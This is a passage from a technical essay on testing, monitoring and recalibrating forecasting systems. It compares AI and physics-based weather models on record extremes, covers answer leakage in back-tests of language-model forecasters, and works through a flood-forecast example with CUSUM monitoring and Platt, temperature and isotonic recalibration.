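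In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. This is common practice because it avoids penalising a model for differences between the two datasets, but it means the models were scored against different targets. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both references. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of two-day forecasts for cases that were records in ERA5.

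| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against HRES-fc0 (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES-fc0 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| Fuxi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES scores worst of the four models against ERA5 and best against HRES-fc0, although the forecasts and selected cases are the same. If each model is scored against its usual reference, as in April, HRES is better by 0.87 to 1.42. For wind, HRES has the smallest error against either reference.

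The reversal for temperature also appears over all cases, not only records. GraphCast has the smaller error against ERA5 (0.98 °C, versus 1.60 °C for HRES), while HRES has the smaller error against HRES-fc0 (0.96 °C, versus 1.36 °C for GraphCast). The reversal also appears in the check that selects cases by forecast. In the 1,716 cases where both models predicted a heat record, GraphCast was closer to ERA5 and HRES was closer to HRES-fc0.

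Choosing the records from ERA5 and then scoring HRES against HRES-fc0 gives HRES a further advantage. Some ERA5 records occur partly because ERA5 is too warm there and then, so HRES-fc0 tends to be cooler in those cases and the target is less extreme. Choosing the records from HRES-fc0 too raises the error of HRES from 0.87 to 1.16 °C, which is still lower than GraphCast's 1.80 °C.

The mismatch between references can't fully explain the April result. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast with extra training on HRES-fc0. When they scored both this version and HRES against HRES-fc0, HRES still had smaller errors on the records.

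The two references often differ on whether a record occurred. For 2022, on a fine grid, the Leipzig researchers counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 cases were records in both. HRES-fc0 has many more extremes in mountains and along coasts, where its finer grid resolves details that ERA5 smooths out. It is also cooler than ERA5 over much of the tropics. An average difference of a few tenths of a degree hardly matters on an ordinary day, but it can move a temperature across the record threshold.

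### Misses and false alarms

Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, compared HRES with operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, another AI model. They tested all four on the same 2022 dates and grid, against the same reference, the ECMWF fields from which the forecasts start. Their counts, rescaled here to 100 observed heat records and pooled over lead times from one to ten days, show how the models differ.

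| Model | Records forecast | Records caught | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES correctly forecast about twice as many heat records as Aurora, but it produced about nine times as many false alarms. If all misses are equally harmful and all false alarms are equally harmful, HRES is better than Aurora only when a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. An official who opens cooling centres might accept the extra false alarms, but a power company that pays for standby capacity might not.

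The researchers then ranked the models with three scores. The first was the mean squared error on observed records only, which excludes false alarms on other days. HRES generally ranked best, as in April.

The second was a threshold-weighted squared error over all cases, on which HRES did considerably worse than every AI model at longer lead times. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's score for heat, while misses made up 58% of Aurora's. But this score also isn't neutral, because it penalises a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 39 °C adds 1 to the score when the temperature reaches 41 °C, and a forecast of 41 °C adds 3 when it reaches only 39 °C. The score is designed to favour forecasts of the average outcome, which is what training on squared error produces.

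For the third score, the researchers converted each model's forecasts into the probabilities that best fitted the outcomes. This removes the effect of forecasting extremes too often or too rarely but keeps the information in the forecasts. HRES no longer consistently came first. Aurora was best for heat ten days ahead, Aurora and GraphCast beat HRES for cold at medium and long lead times, and the differences for wind shrank with lead time. The researchers fitted the probabilities to the same data they used for scoring, so the results show the most that a correction might achieve.

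A separate breakdown of the second score gave similar results. The models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, although Pangu-Weather consistently had the least, and most of the difference in their scores came from miscalibration. The April result is therefore reproducible, but it covers only errors on days when a record occurred. It does not establish that physics-based forecasts of records are better for every user.

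### Comparing ensembles

Comparing ensembles avoids setting an average against a single run, because both systems issue probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* tests two operational AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The test covers temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, with HRES-fc0 as the main reference. It also includes a version of the ECMWF ensemble with a standard statistical correction. The table gives results for heat records. The first two columns of figures are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers all lead times.

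| Ensemble | Reduction in Brier score compared with raw ECMWF | Observed records divided by forecast records | Share of records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

Both AI ensembles were better than either version of the ECMWF ensemble at forecasting whether records would occur, and their forecasts implied nearly the right number of records. The raw ECMWF ensemble's forecasts implied only about two-thirds as many as occurred. Thirty-six hours before London's record heat of 19 July 2022, every member of that ensemble forecast a temperature below the one recorded.

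The last column covers only cases in which a record occurred, so it leaves out false alarms. The corrected ECMWF ensemble looks as good as the AI ensembles there partly because it forecasts about 40% too many records. Its Brier score, which includes false alarms, is worse.

Measurements from 5,778 weather stations support the main result. WeatherNext 2 had a 10% lower Brier score than the raw ECMWF ensemble for station records three days ahead, and a 19% lower score at three and a half days. WeatherGen's scores were 7% and 16% lower. All the ensembles missed more records at stations than on the grid. About half of the station records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF.

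The AI advantage is much less consistent when ERA5 is the reference. ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for heat records three days ahead, while the AI ensembles were better at three and a half days. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020 showed the opposite pattern to the operational models. It clearly beat the ECMWF ensemble against ERA5 but scored worst of all the models against HRES-fc0. An AI model reproduces the biases of the dataset it learned from, so scoring it against that dataset favours it. The station results are valuable because none of the AI models trained directly on station readings, although many of those readings were used to make both ERA5 and HRES-fc0.

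### Skill far beyond the record

A forecast system might do well when a record is broken by a tenth of a degree but fail when it is broken by five degrees, so Van Velthoven and colleagues measured how far beyond the record each case was. Their unit was the local year-to-year standard deviation of that month's most extreme value. They tested four AI ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast) on a 1.5-degree grid, about 170 km at the equator. Their records covered 1979 to 2021, and their main reference was ERA5.

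For heat two days ahead, the threshold-weighted CRPS of the AI ensembles was 18–34% lower than that of the ECMWF ensemble with the threshold at the record, and 55–62% lower with the threshold two standard deviations beyond it. Ten days ahead, the AI ensembles' advantage was smaller but still grew with distance from the record, from 2–10% to 26–46%.

This is evidence against the view that AI weather models generally fail on record-breaking weather, but it rests on very few extreme events. Of the 5,129 cases of record heat on the grid in 2022, only 28 were more than two standard deviations beyond the record. Each case is one grid cell at one time, so the 28 could come from only a few heatwaves.

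Most of the improvement also came from cases in which the event did not happen. When the threshold was the record itself, cases in which it wasn't broken accounted for 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement two days ahead and for 54–58% of the improvement of the other three. At two standard deviations, three of the four AI ensembles scored worse than ECMWF's ensemble on the 28 cases in which the event occurred. They scored better overall because ECMWF's ensemble gave too much probability to such heat where it didn't occur. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting skill, but it doesn't show that a model can forecast unprecedented heat when it does occur.

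The results for cold are better evidence of that ability. Across the 203 cases of cold more than two standard deviations beyond the record, all four AI ensembles improved on ECMWF. WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted CRPS for these cases was 0.38 °C, about half of ECMWF's 0.74 °C.

Results for wind were mixed. Two days ahead, with the threshold set at the record, three AI ensembles scored 16–19% better than ECMWF's ensemble on the threshold-weighted CRPS, while the small GenCast scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead, with the threshold two standard deviations beyond the record, only ArchesWeatherGen still scored better than ECMWF's ensemble. The total probability WeatherNext 2 assigned to winds that strong was more than five times what their frequency justified.

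### Two ratios above 1

Both ensemble papers report an occurrence ratio above 1 for ECMWF's forecasts of extreme heat, but the ratios mean opposite things. The Leipzig researchers divide the number of records observed by the number forecast, so their ratio of 1.48 means the ensemble forecast too few. Van Velthoven and colleagues divide the number forecast by the number observed, so their ratio of 8.31 means it forecast far too many. Their ratio would be 0.12 under the Leipzig definition.

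Even with the same definition, the papers have opposite results, but they measure different things. The 1.48 figure covers every heat record on a fine grid, three days ahead, measured against HRES-fc0. The 8.31 figure covers only heat more than two standard deviations beyond the record, on a coarse grid, two days ahead, measured against ERA5. The papers also use different periods to define the records.

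Changing the reference alone would not remove the larger excess. On the coarse grid, HRES-fc0 has 21 cases of such extreme heat and ERA5 has 28. The forecasts would stay the same, so switching from ERA5 to HRES-fc0 would raise the ratio from about 8 to about 11 if the cases had equal weight.

An ensemble can forecast too few records overall and still forecast too many of the most extreme ones. This could happen if its members are too cool or too similar in most places but one standard deviation too warm in a few. If temperatures follow a bell curve, that warm bias multiplies the forecast chance of passing a level two standard deviations above the mean by 7, and the chance of passing one four standard deviations above it by 43. A few places with a warm bias could produce most of the forecasts of extreme heat. Neither paper tests this explanation. A direct test would calculate both ratios from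 the same forecasts, at the same thresholds and on the same grid.

Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that part of the AI advantage might come from such a mismatch, because ERA5 defines the records and most of the AI models were trained on it. When the reference was HRES-fc0, the three ensembles trained on ERA5 were generally worse than ECMWF's at the heat record itself. Further beyond the record, they improved and in most cases overtook ECMWF's, so the growth of the AI advantage with distance from the record does not depend entirely on the choice of reference.

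### What is settled and what is open

The evidence no longer supports a general claim that AI models fail to forecast temperatures beyond local records. In 2022, the two operational AI ensembles forecast record heat better than ECMWF's ensemble did, whether checked against HRES-fc0 or weather stations, although Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble extrapolating. The April study's warning still applies to AI models that issue a single value, which is not a worst-case estimate.

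These results do not show that AI models can extrapolate without limit. A temperature never recorded in London may have been recorded in Madrid, and a global model's training data includes both cities. The tests also cover only one or two years and compare AI with the 2022 version of ECMWF's ensemble, whose resolution has since increased.

The question is open for wind. HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records, whether measured against ERA5 or HRES-fc0. But when HRES and an AI model both forecast a record, the AI models were closer to ERA5, and results against HRES-fc0 were mixed. Results also differ among the AI ensembles. A 1.5-degree grid can't resolve gusts, which cause much of the damage in a storm.

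None of the four studies scored rain. Zhang and colleagues left it out because rainfall in ERA5 has large regional biases, and the evidence they cite on rain comes from individual events, such as GraphCast's good forecast of the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024. For tropical cyclones, Biegert and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI models forecast tracks at least as well as physics-based models but persistently underestimated intensity and peak winds. The ensemble comparisons do not show whether AI ensembles still underestimate both.

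Settling these questions would take several years of forecasts from every member of each ensemble, for the same dates and lead times, with a clear record of which years each AI model trained on. Researchers would need to score the forecasts against direct measurements, such as those from rain gauges and wind instruments, and count storms and heatwaves instead of grid cells. Reforecasts can't replace these forecasts if the AI model trained on the decades they cover, so researchers will have to wait for new record-breaking events or retrain the model without the old ones.

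## Testing and monitoring a system as conditions change

The dispute over record-breaking weather was largely about how researchers set up their tests. Operators of forecast systems face similar choices before putting a system into use. Conditions keep changing after testing, so operators also have to keep checking the forecasts once the system is in use.

### Splitting the test data

Developers often set aside a random fifth of their cases for testing. When events come in clusters, the training set will then usually include cases from the same cluster as a test event. Suppose each of the town's floods lasts three days and a random 80% of days go into the training set. For any flood day in the test set, there is a 96% chance that the training set contains at least one other day of the same flood. The model can then score well by matching test days to storms in its training data, which won't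 help it forecast new floods.

Splitting by time avoids this problem. A developer might train on the years up to 2019 and test on later ones, leaving a gap of a few weeks so that no storm falls on both sides. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends such gaps, known as embargo windows, and walk-forward tests, which move the split forward in steps and test each version of the model on the period after its training data.

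Splitting the data by place tests whether a system works in places where it has no records. The developer leaves all the records from a gauge or hospital out of the training data, instead of a random share from each. *LaSCal*, by Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, describes a collection of wildlife photographs whose test set comes from camera locations absent from the training set, where the light, backgrounds and vegetation are different.

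Evaluators who can't choose a model's training data can still choose the years they test it on. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones from years after each model's training period. The newest, FGN, which is the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave a higher probability density than ECMWF's ensemble to the actual positions of about 90% of the 41 storms scored in 2025. It still underestimated peak winds, and its rank histograms showed calibration errors.

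The selection of storms limits these results. Every forecast began shortly before a real cyclone's first reported wind, so the test could not count false alarms about cyclones that never formed. The researchers also left out 12 of the 53 storms in 2025 because too few ensemble members contained a matching cyclone.

### Removing the extremes and retraining

Even when data are split by time, the training data may include storms as severe as those in the test data. To find out whether a model can forecast storms more severe than any it was trained on, researchers can remove the most extreme storms from the training data, retrain the model and test it on the storms they removed.

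Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, without any global weather snapshot in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed about a quarter of the training data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest classes. As a control, they trained another version with all the strong storms kept and the same number of other snapshots removed at random. They tested these two versions, and a third trained on all the data, on 20 storms of roughly Category 5 from 2018 to 2023.

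The version trained without strong tropical storms could not forecast them. Its forecast intensification slowed sharply as a storm's pressure approached 988 hPa, and its typical forecast barely went below 980 hPa, whereas Category 5 storms in this dataset fall below 970 hPa. When a storm was already stronger than any in the training set at the start of the forecast, the model predicted that it would weaken. The control did about as well as the version trained on all the data, so the smaller amount of training data did not cause the failure.

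Standard scores did not reveal that the model would mistake a Category 5 storm for a Category 3. All three versions had similar accuracy for global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones.

Some skill carried over from one ocean to another. The researchers trained two more versions, one without strong storms from the western Pacific and one without strong storms from the North Atlantic. Each version forecast that every test storm in the region whose strong storms it had not seen would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. The version without strong Pacific storms matched the fully trained one on 3 of 13 western Pacific storms. Low-pressure storms outside the tropics were in all the training sets but did not help, because different physical processes drive them. A model needs examples that behave similarly, not just ones with equally low pressure.

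FourCastNet is an older model that issues a single forecast, and the researchers expect newer models to have the same limit but did not show it. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same team, examined how newer models forecast the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and another AI model, AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm.

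To find out how GraphCast managed this, the researchers trained it further on altered data. They capped rainfall at 30 mm in similar storms elsewhere and left Dubai's records unchanged. The rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm, although the model still forecast the winds and pressure well. Sun and colleagues concluded that GraphCast had learned from heavier storms in other regions rather than extrapolating from lighter ones in Dubai.

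However, capping the rainfall totals provides weaker evidence than removing the storms would. The altered data paired powerful storms with false totals, which could train even a model that could extrapolate not to forecast above the cap. Removing the storms and retraining GraphCast from scratch would settle whether it can extrapolate, but would take far more computing time.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more positive result for StormGen, a model that generates artificial rainstorms. Its developers withheld the most severe storms from training, then had the model generate 32 versions of each from its initial rainfall. The artificial storms extended well into the range missing from the training data. But the developers had told StormGen to produce an extreme storm each time, so the test doesn't show that the model would assign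 such storms the right probability, only that it can generate them.

The town could remove its ten largest floods from the training data, retrain the system and see what probabilities it gives for those days. The town should also train a second version without ten ordinary floods, for comparison. The result would apply more to the training method than to the system in service, which has already learned from the large floods.

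### Testing at a new site

A hospital that buys a forecast system usually has only the developer's test results, which come from other hospitals. Such results failed to carry over in the well-known case of the Epic sepsis model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, including 2,552 with sepsis.

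The developer had reported ROC areas of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63 and found poor calibration. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Recalibration could have corrected the probabilities but not made the model much better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

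Performance can also change over time at the same site. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from US veterans' hospital records and followed them for nine years. All seven increasingly overestimated risk, but their discrimination held up, so a hospital that tracked only the area under the ROC curve would have missed the change. The overestimation grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

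A hospital new to the system can first run it silently, so that it issues forecasts for real patients but staff don't see them. The hospital then compares the forecasts with the outcomes. This takes longer than testing on old records, but it exposes faults such as laboratory results that arrive too late for the forecast. The hospital should settle its definition of the outcome before the test begins, because a different definition of sepsis changes both the base rate and the apparent accuracy.

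### How back-tests leak answers

The best test uses forecasts made before anyone knew the outcome. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that Google's cyclone model, WeatherNext Cyclones, has run live since June 2025 and sends its forecasts to the US National Hurricane Center. If the full record is public, nobody can change such forecasts afterwards or leave out the poor ones.

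Live tests are slow, so developers often use back-tests, in which a system forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. Back-tests are especially risky with language models, whose training text may include the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) identifies several ways answers can leak into these tests.

The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. Suppose a tester in 2025 needs questions with known answers and reuses one from 2021 that asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if it was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another gave away their answers in a similar way. Questions written from news reports can be easy to guess for a different reason, which is that the reports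 mostly cover things that happened. In one such set, even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of the yes-or-no answers right.

Search tools also leak answers. A search limited to January through September 2024 returned a page, supposedly from January, that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October. Even a correctly dated page can leak information if the search engine ranks it highly because of later events.

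It is harder to check whether a model's training data contained the answers. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date when the data should end, but some models have been trained on information about later events. A common check compares scores on questions resolved before and after the cutoff and treats a better score on the older questions as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, compared earlier and later questions in the same way for five leading models, but used only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorized the answers, yet four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because their training data was more up to date for events closer to the cutoff.

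Partial leakage is enough to distort a score. Suppose a forecast made without leaked information gives an event a 40% chance and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better). If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, from 40% to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of back-test data can separate leakage from legitimate knowledge without an outside reference. One reference is the cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden jump in error at the cutoff suggests memorization. Another is an older model that cannot have been trained on the answers but whose accuracy declines with time in the same way. With these methods, they found a jump at the cutoff in one case. In five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check, they found no significant leakage at the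 tested cutoffs, though a small amount could have gone undetected.

### Language models on questions without answers yet

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models only on events that have not yet happened. Epoch AI explains that this removes the risk of the answers being in the training data. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the rest are generated automatically from databases of conflicts, economic figures and share prices.

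In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that leading models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024, so the models were being compared with people who were no longer taking part. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but its objection is sound, because the two groups did not answer the same questions at the same time. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment.

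Market questions raise another difficulty, because the models receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. A model that copied the price would therefore score very well without adding any information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives some evidence that a model can add information. On a separate set of market questions, its system scored worse than the market, but a combination of the two beat the market alone.

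*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters led AI systems in live contests for four successive quarters up to mid-2025, though the lead was not statistically significant in one quarter. These results predate the latest models.

Equal average scores would not show that the models' small probabilities are right. ForecastBench ranks forecasters by a rescaled Brier score, which barely distinguishes a forecast of 0.1% from one of 1%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that most of the questions resolved so far are short-term.

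Studies that measure calibration directly have found large errors. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models from late 2025 on 300 prediction-market questions. Their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.12 to 0.395, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than an uninformed baseline. The questions were mostly not about rare events, because the baseline scored about 0.24, which is what a constant forecast would score if the event happened in 40% or 60% of cases. Checking a model's 1% forecasts takes hundreds of questions on which it forecasts 1%. Until someone collects them, a risk manager has little reason to trust a language model's forecast of 1% more than its forecast of 3%.

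### How familiar the inputs are

Once a system is in use, its inputs arrive before the outcomes, so they offer the earliest sign of trouble. The simplest check flags any input outside the range of the training data, but it misses unusual combinations of values that are each within range.

The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account. For two inputs, measured as numbers of standard deviations x and z from their averages and with correlation ρ, it is

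d = √[(x² − 2ρxz + z²) / (1 − ρ²)]

Suppose rainfall and upstream river flow have a correlation of 0.8. A day on which both are two standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1. If rainfall is two standard deviations above average and flow is two below, the distance is 6.3. Neither value is remarkable alone, but heavy rain with very low flow is rare and could mean that a sensor has failed.

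During the Dubai storm, high wind and humidity near the city together carried more moisture northwards than on any day in the training data, although neither was unprecedented on its own. GraphCast still forecast the storm well, so an unfamiliar input does not always mean a bad forecast.

A model can also make a bad forecast from an input that resembles its training data. In the FourCastNet experiment, very low pressure was common outside the tropics in the training data, so a check of pressure across the whole globe would not have flagged the Category 5 storms that the model failed to forecast.

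Monitoring a system's inputs cannot detect a change that doesn't affect them, such as new paving upstream of the town. Unfamiliar inputs are therefore a reason to be cautious about a particular forecast, but judging the whole system requires checking its forecasts against outcomes.

### Observed minus expected events

The most direct running check adds up the difference between each outcome y (1 or 0) and its forecast probability p:

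D = Σ (y − p)

If the forecasts are calibrated, D averages zero. If the cases are also independent, its variance is Σ p(1 − p). The flood system forecast 138 floods in 10,000 cases and 100 occurred, so D is 100 − 138 = −38. The standard deviation is about 10, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the total combines two opposite errors. D is +9 for the 0.2% forecasts, which were too low, and −47 for the 40% forecasts, which were too high. The town should keep a separate total for each group.

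*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) used the same comparison once, at the end of an experiment. A language model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems it had chosen. Its forecasts implied about 54 solutions, but it found 9. The paper puts the chance of so few solutions at about 1 in 10²⁴ if the forecasts were right and the problems independent. That figure is too extreme because several of the solved problems were closely linked, but no plausible amount of linkage would explain the shortfall.

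For continuous monitoring, D has two weaknesses. If someone checks it every day against a fixed 5% limit, chance alone will eventually push it over. A long period with fewer floods than forecast can also build up a surplus that hides a later deterioration. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, deals with both. To watch for a doubling of the flood risk, the town can update a score C each day:

new C = max(0, old C + y − 1.5p)

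The forecast risk multiplied by 1.5 is halfway between that risk and double it, so C tends to fall if the forecasts are right and to rise if floods have become twice as common. After a 5% forecast, for example, a flood adds 0.925 to C and a dry day subtracts 0.075. C never goes below zero, so quiet years can't build up a negative total that would offset later floods.

Suppose the town has corrected its three forecasts to 0.3%, 5% and 16.5%, which together imply about 3.65 flood days a year. The town must now choose the value of C that triggers an alarm. The table gives approximate averages, assuming floods are independent.

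| Alarm when C reaches | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 4 | 16 years | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 38 years | 2.1 years |

If floods come in groups of three, the town should count each group as one episode and expect about 1.2 episodes a year. An alarm set at 3 would then give a false alarm once every 20 years and take about three years to detect a doubling of the risk. Several towns on similar rivers could shorten that delay by pooling their records. The town could use a second score, which adds 0.75p − y each day, to detect a halving of the risk.

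The town can also monitor a lower river level that the water passes more often. In the comparison of weather ensembles for 2022, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* found that heat records were 1.48 times as common as ECMWF's raw ensemble predicted three days ahead, while temperatures above the local 90th percentile were 1.14 times as common. Checking only the more common event would have revealed the direction of the error for records but greatly understated its size. Calibration also varied with the time of day, so a monitor that pools day and night could miss a problem in one of them.

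### Late outcomes

A forecaster can score a flood forecast for tomorrow the day after, but a bank may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults. Scoring cases as soon as their outcomes are known overstates the default rate, because a default can happen at any time while a borrower counts as safe only at the end of the year. Suppose a bank gives 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default within a year, the forecasts are right, and defaults are spread evenly. After six months, about 25 borrowers have defaulted and no one has completed the year, so the default rate among cases with a known outcome is 100%.

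The bank can fix this by scoring a case only when its full period has ended, whatever happened earlier. It can also ask for a separate forecast of default within three months, which it can check sooner. That helps only if problems with the short forecast also appear in the long one. Waiting for a period to end, whatever its length, adds to the time the monitor needs to raise an alarm.

### Outcomes changed by the warning

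A successful warning can make the forecast look wrong. If a hospital gives antibiotics to every patient with a high forecast risk of sepsis, fewer of them will develop it. Suppose 200 patients each have a forecast risk of 16.5%, which would mean 33 cases without treatment. If treatment prevents half of those cases, the hospital observes about 16. It would observe the same number if the true risk had been half the forecast and the treatment had done nothing.

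Recalibrating to those outcomes would be dangerous. The new forecasts would be about 8%, so doctors might stop treating the patients, and the cases would return. The operator therefore has to decide whether the probability refers to the risk with or without treatment. A forecast of the risk without treatment helps doctors decide whether to treat, but the operator cannot check it directly against the outcomes of treated patients.

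Sometimes scoring forecasts against a different outcome avoids the problem. Sandbags protect houses but hardly change the river, so the town should score its forecasts against the river level instead of the damage. If an engineer opens a sluice after a warning, the river level changes too, and the operator needs a record of who acted, when and why. People act where they see the most danger, so comparing cases where they acted with cases where they didn't is not enough. Randomly withholding some warnings would give a fair comparison, but this is acceptable only where there is real doubt that the warnings help.

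### Estimating calibration without outcomes

Popordanoska and colleagues offer a way to estimate calibration error before any new outcomes arrive. Their method, LaSCal, needs old cases with outcomes and new cases without them. It makes the same assumption as the odds formula, that only the base rate has changed. Let w be the new base rate divided by the old one. The event rate among new cases with forecast p is then

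w × (share of old cases with forecast p and an event) / (share of new cases with forecast p)

The method estimates w from the new mix of forecasts. In the town's old records, 33% of floods and 1.7% of dry days followed a forecast of 40%. Suppose the number of 40% forecasts per 10,000 days now rises from 200 to 231. A base rate of 2% would produce this increase, so w is 2. The flood rate after a 40% forecast is then 2 × 0.0033/0.0231, or about 29%.

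More frequent storms could also produce the same new mix of forecasts, and the flood rate for each forecast would then not change.

| Forecast | New days | Flood rate if only the base rate changed | Flood rate if only the weather changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8,937 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 832 | 9.6% | 5% |
| 40% | 231 | 29% | 16.5% |
| Total floods | 10,000 | 200 | 107 |

The town cannot tell from the new forecasts which column is right. The difference between the columns comes entirely from the assumption that only the base rate changed, which suits disease outbreaks better than weather. If paving changed the river's response, the mix of forecasts might stay the same, and the method would not detect the problem.

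The method also needs many cases. An increase from 200 to 231 is so small that chance alone could put the estimated base rate anywhere from about 1% to 3%. In tests on images of tissue that might contain breast cancer, LaSCal's estimates of calibration error stayed close to the true error, even when tumours became much more common. The estimates were least accurate with 1,000 images, where they tended to be too high, and the researchers suggest using about 4,000. At least a sixth of the images showed tumours, so 4,000 would include more than 600 events. At a base rate of 1%, the town would need some 180 years of daily forecasts to record as many. LaSCal is therefore better suited to common outcomes whose labels arrive slowly than to rare events.

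### When to repair and when to withdraw

The operator should set the rules for acting on an alarm before the system goes into use, because people easily explain away an alarm about a system they depend on. The right response depends on what has failed.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A broken sensor, missing data or a changed definition of the outcome | Suspend the forecasts affected until someone fixes the fault |
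| An unfamiliar input | Keep the forecast but mark it as unverified, and consult another source |
| Observed events differ from expected ones, but higher forecasts still mean higher risk | Repair the probabilities |
| Discrimination has fallen, or a constant forecast of the base rate scores better even after repair | Withdraw the system |
| The system fails for one kind of case only | Withdraw it for those cases |
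| Too few events to judge | Limit the decisions that may rest on the forecast, and keep collecting outcomes |

The language model that predicted 54 solutions and found 9 is a candidate for repair, because the problems it rated highly were still more likely to be solved. The sepsis model in Michigan was a stronger candidate for withdrawal, because its main weakness was distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms would call for partial withdrawal, because it still forecast cyclones' paths well but not their strength.

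How much evidence the operator waits for should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. One flood after a forecast of 0.2% is weak evidence that the forecasts are wrong, but the town should investigate it the same week, since a blocked culvert or a broken gauge is quick to find and a CUSUM could take years to reach its limit. Meanwhile, forecasters can fall back on an older model or on a fixed rule, such as issuing a warning whenever the river passes 3 metres. A withdrawn system should return to use only after it has passed a test on cases that date from after the change and that the people repairing it have not used.

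## Recalibrating probabilities

If higher forecasts still go with higher risk but the probabilities are wrong, the operator can correct the model's output without changing the model. Recalibration uses past forecasts and their outcomes to fit a function that converts each forecast probability into a more accurate one. This does not require access to the model's workings, but the past cases must be ones the model did not train on, because many models look better calibrated on their training data than on new cases.

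### Three standard methods

Logistic scaling, or Platt scaling, adjusts the log odds of a forecast, log(p/(1 − p)), with two constants:

new log odds = a × old log odds + b

Logistic regression finds the a and b that give the best logarithmic score on the past cases. Changing b raises or lowers every forecast, and an a below 1 brings the log odds closer together. Tasche points out that some people call a different formula "Platt scaling", one that multiplies p itself by a and gives different results.

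Temperature scaling has only one constant, the temperature T. It divides the log odds by T, which is the same as setting a to 1/T and b to zero. In a model with many classes, it divides every class score by T.

Isotonic regression assumes only that higher forecasts should mean higher risk. It merges neighbouring forecasts into groups with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which is also used for reliability diagrams, and replaces the forecasts in each group with the event's observed frequency in that group.

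The table shows the result of fitting each method to the flood system's 10,000 cases.

| Method | Lowest group | Middle group | Top group | Brier score |
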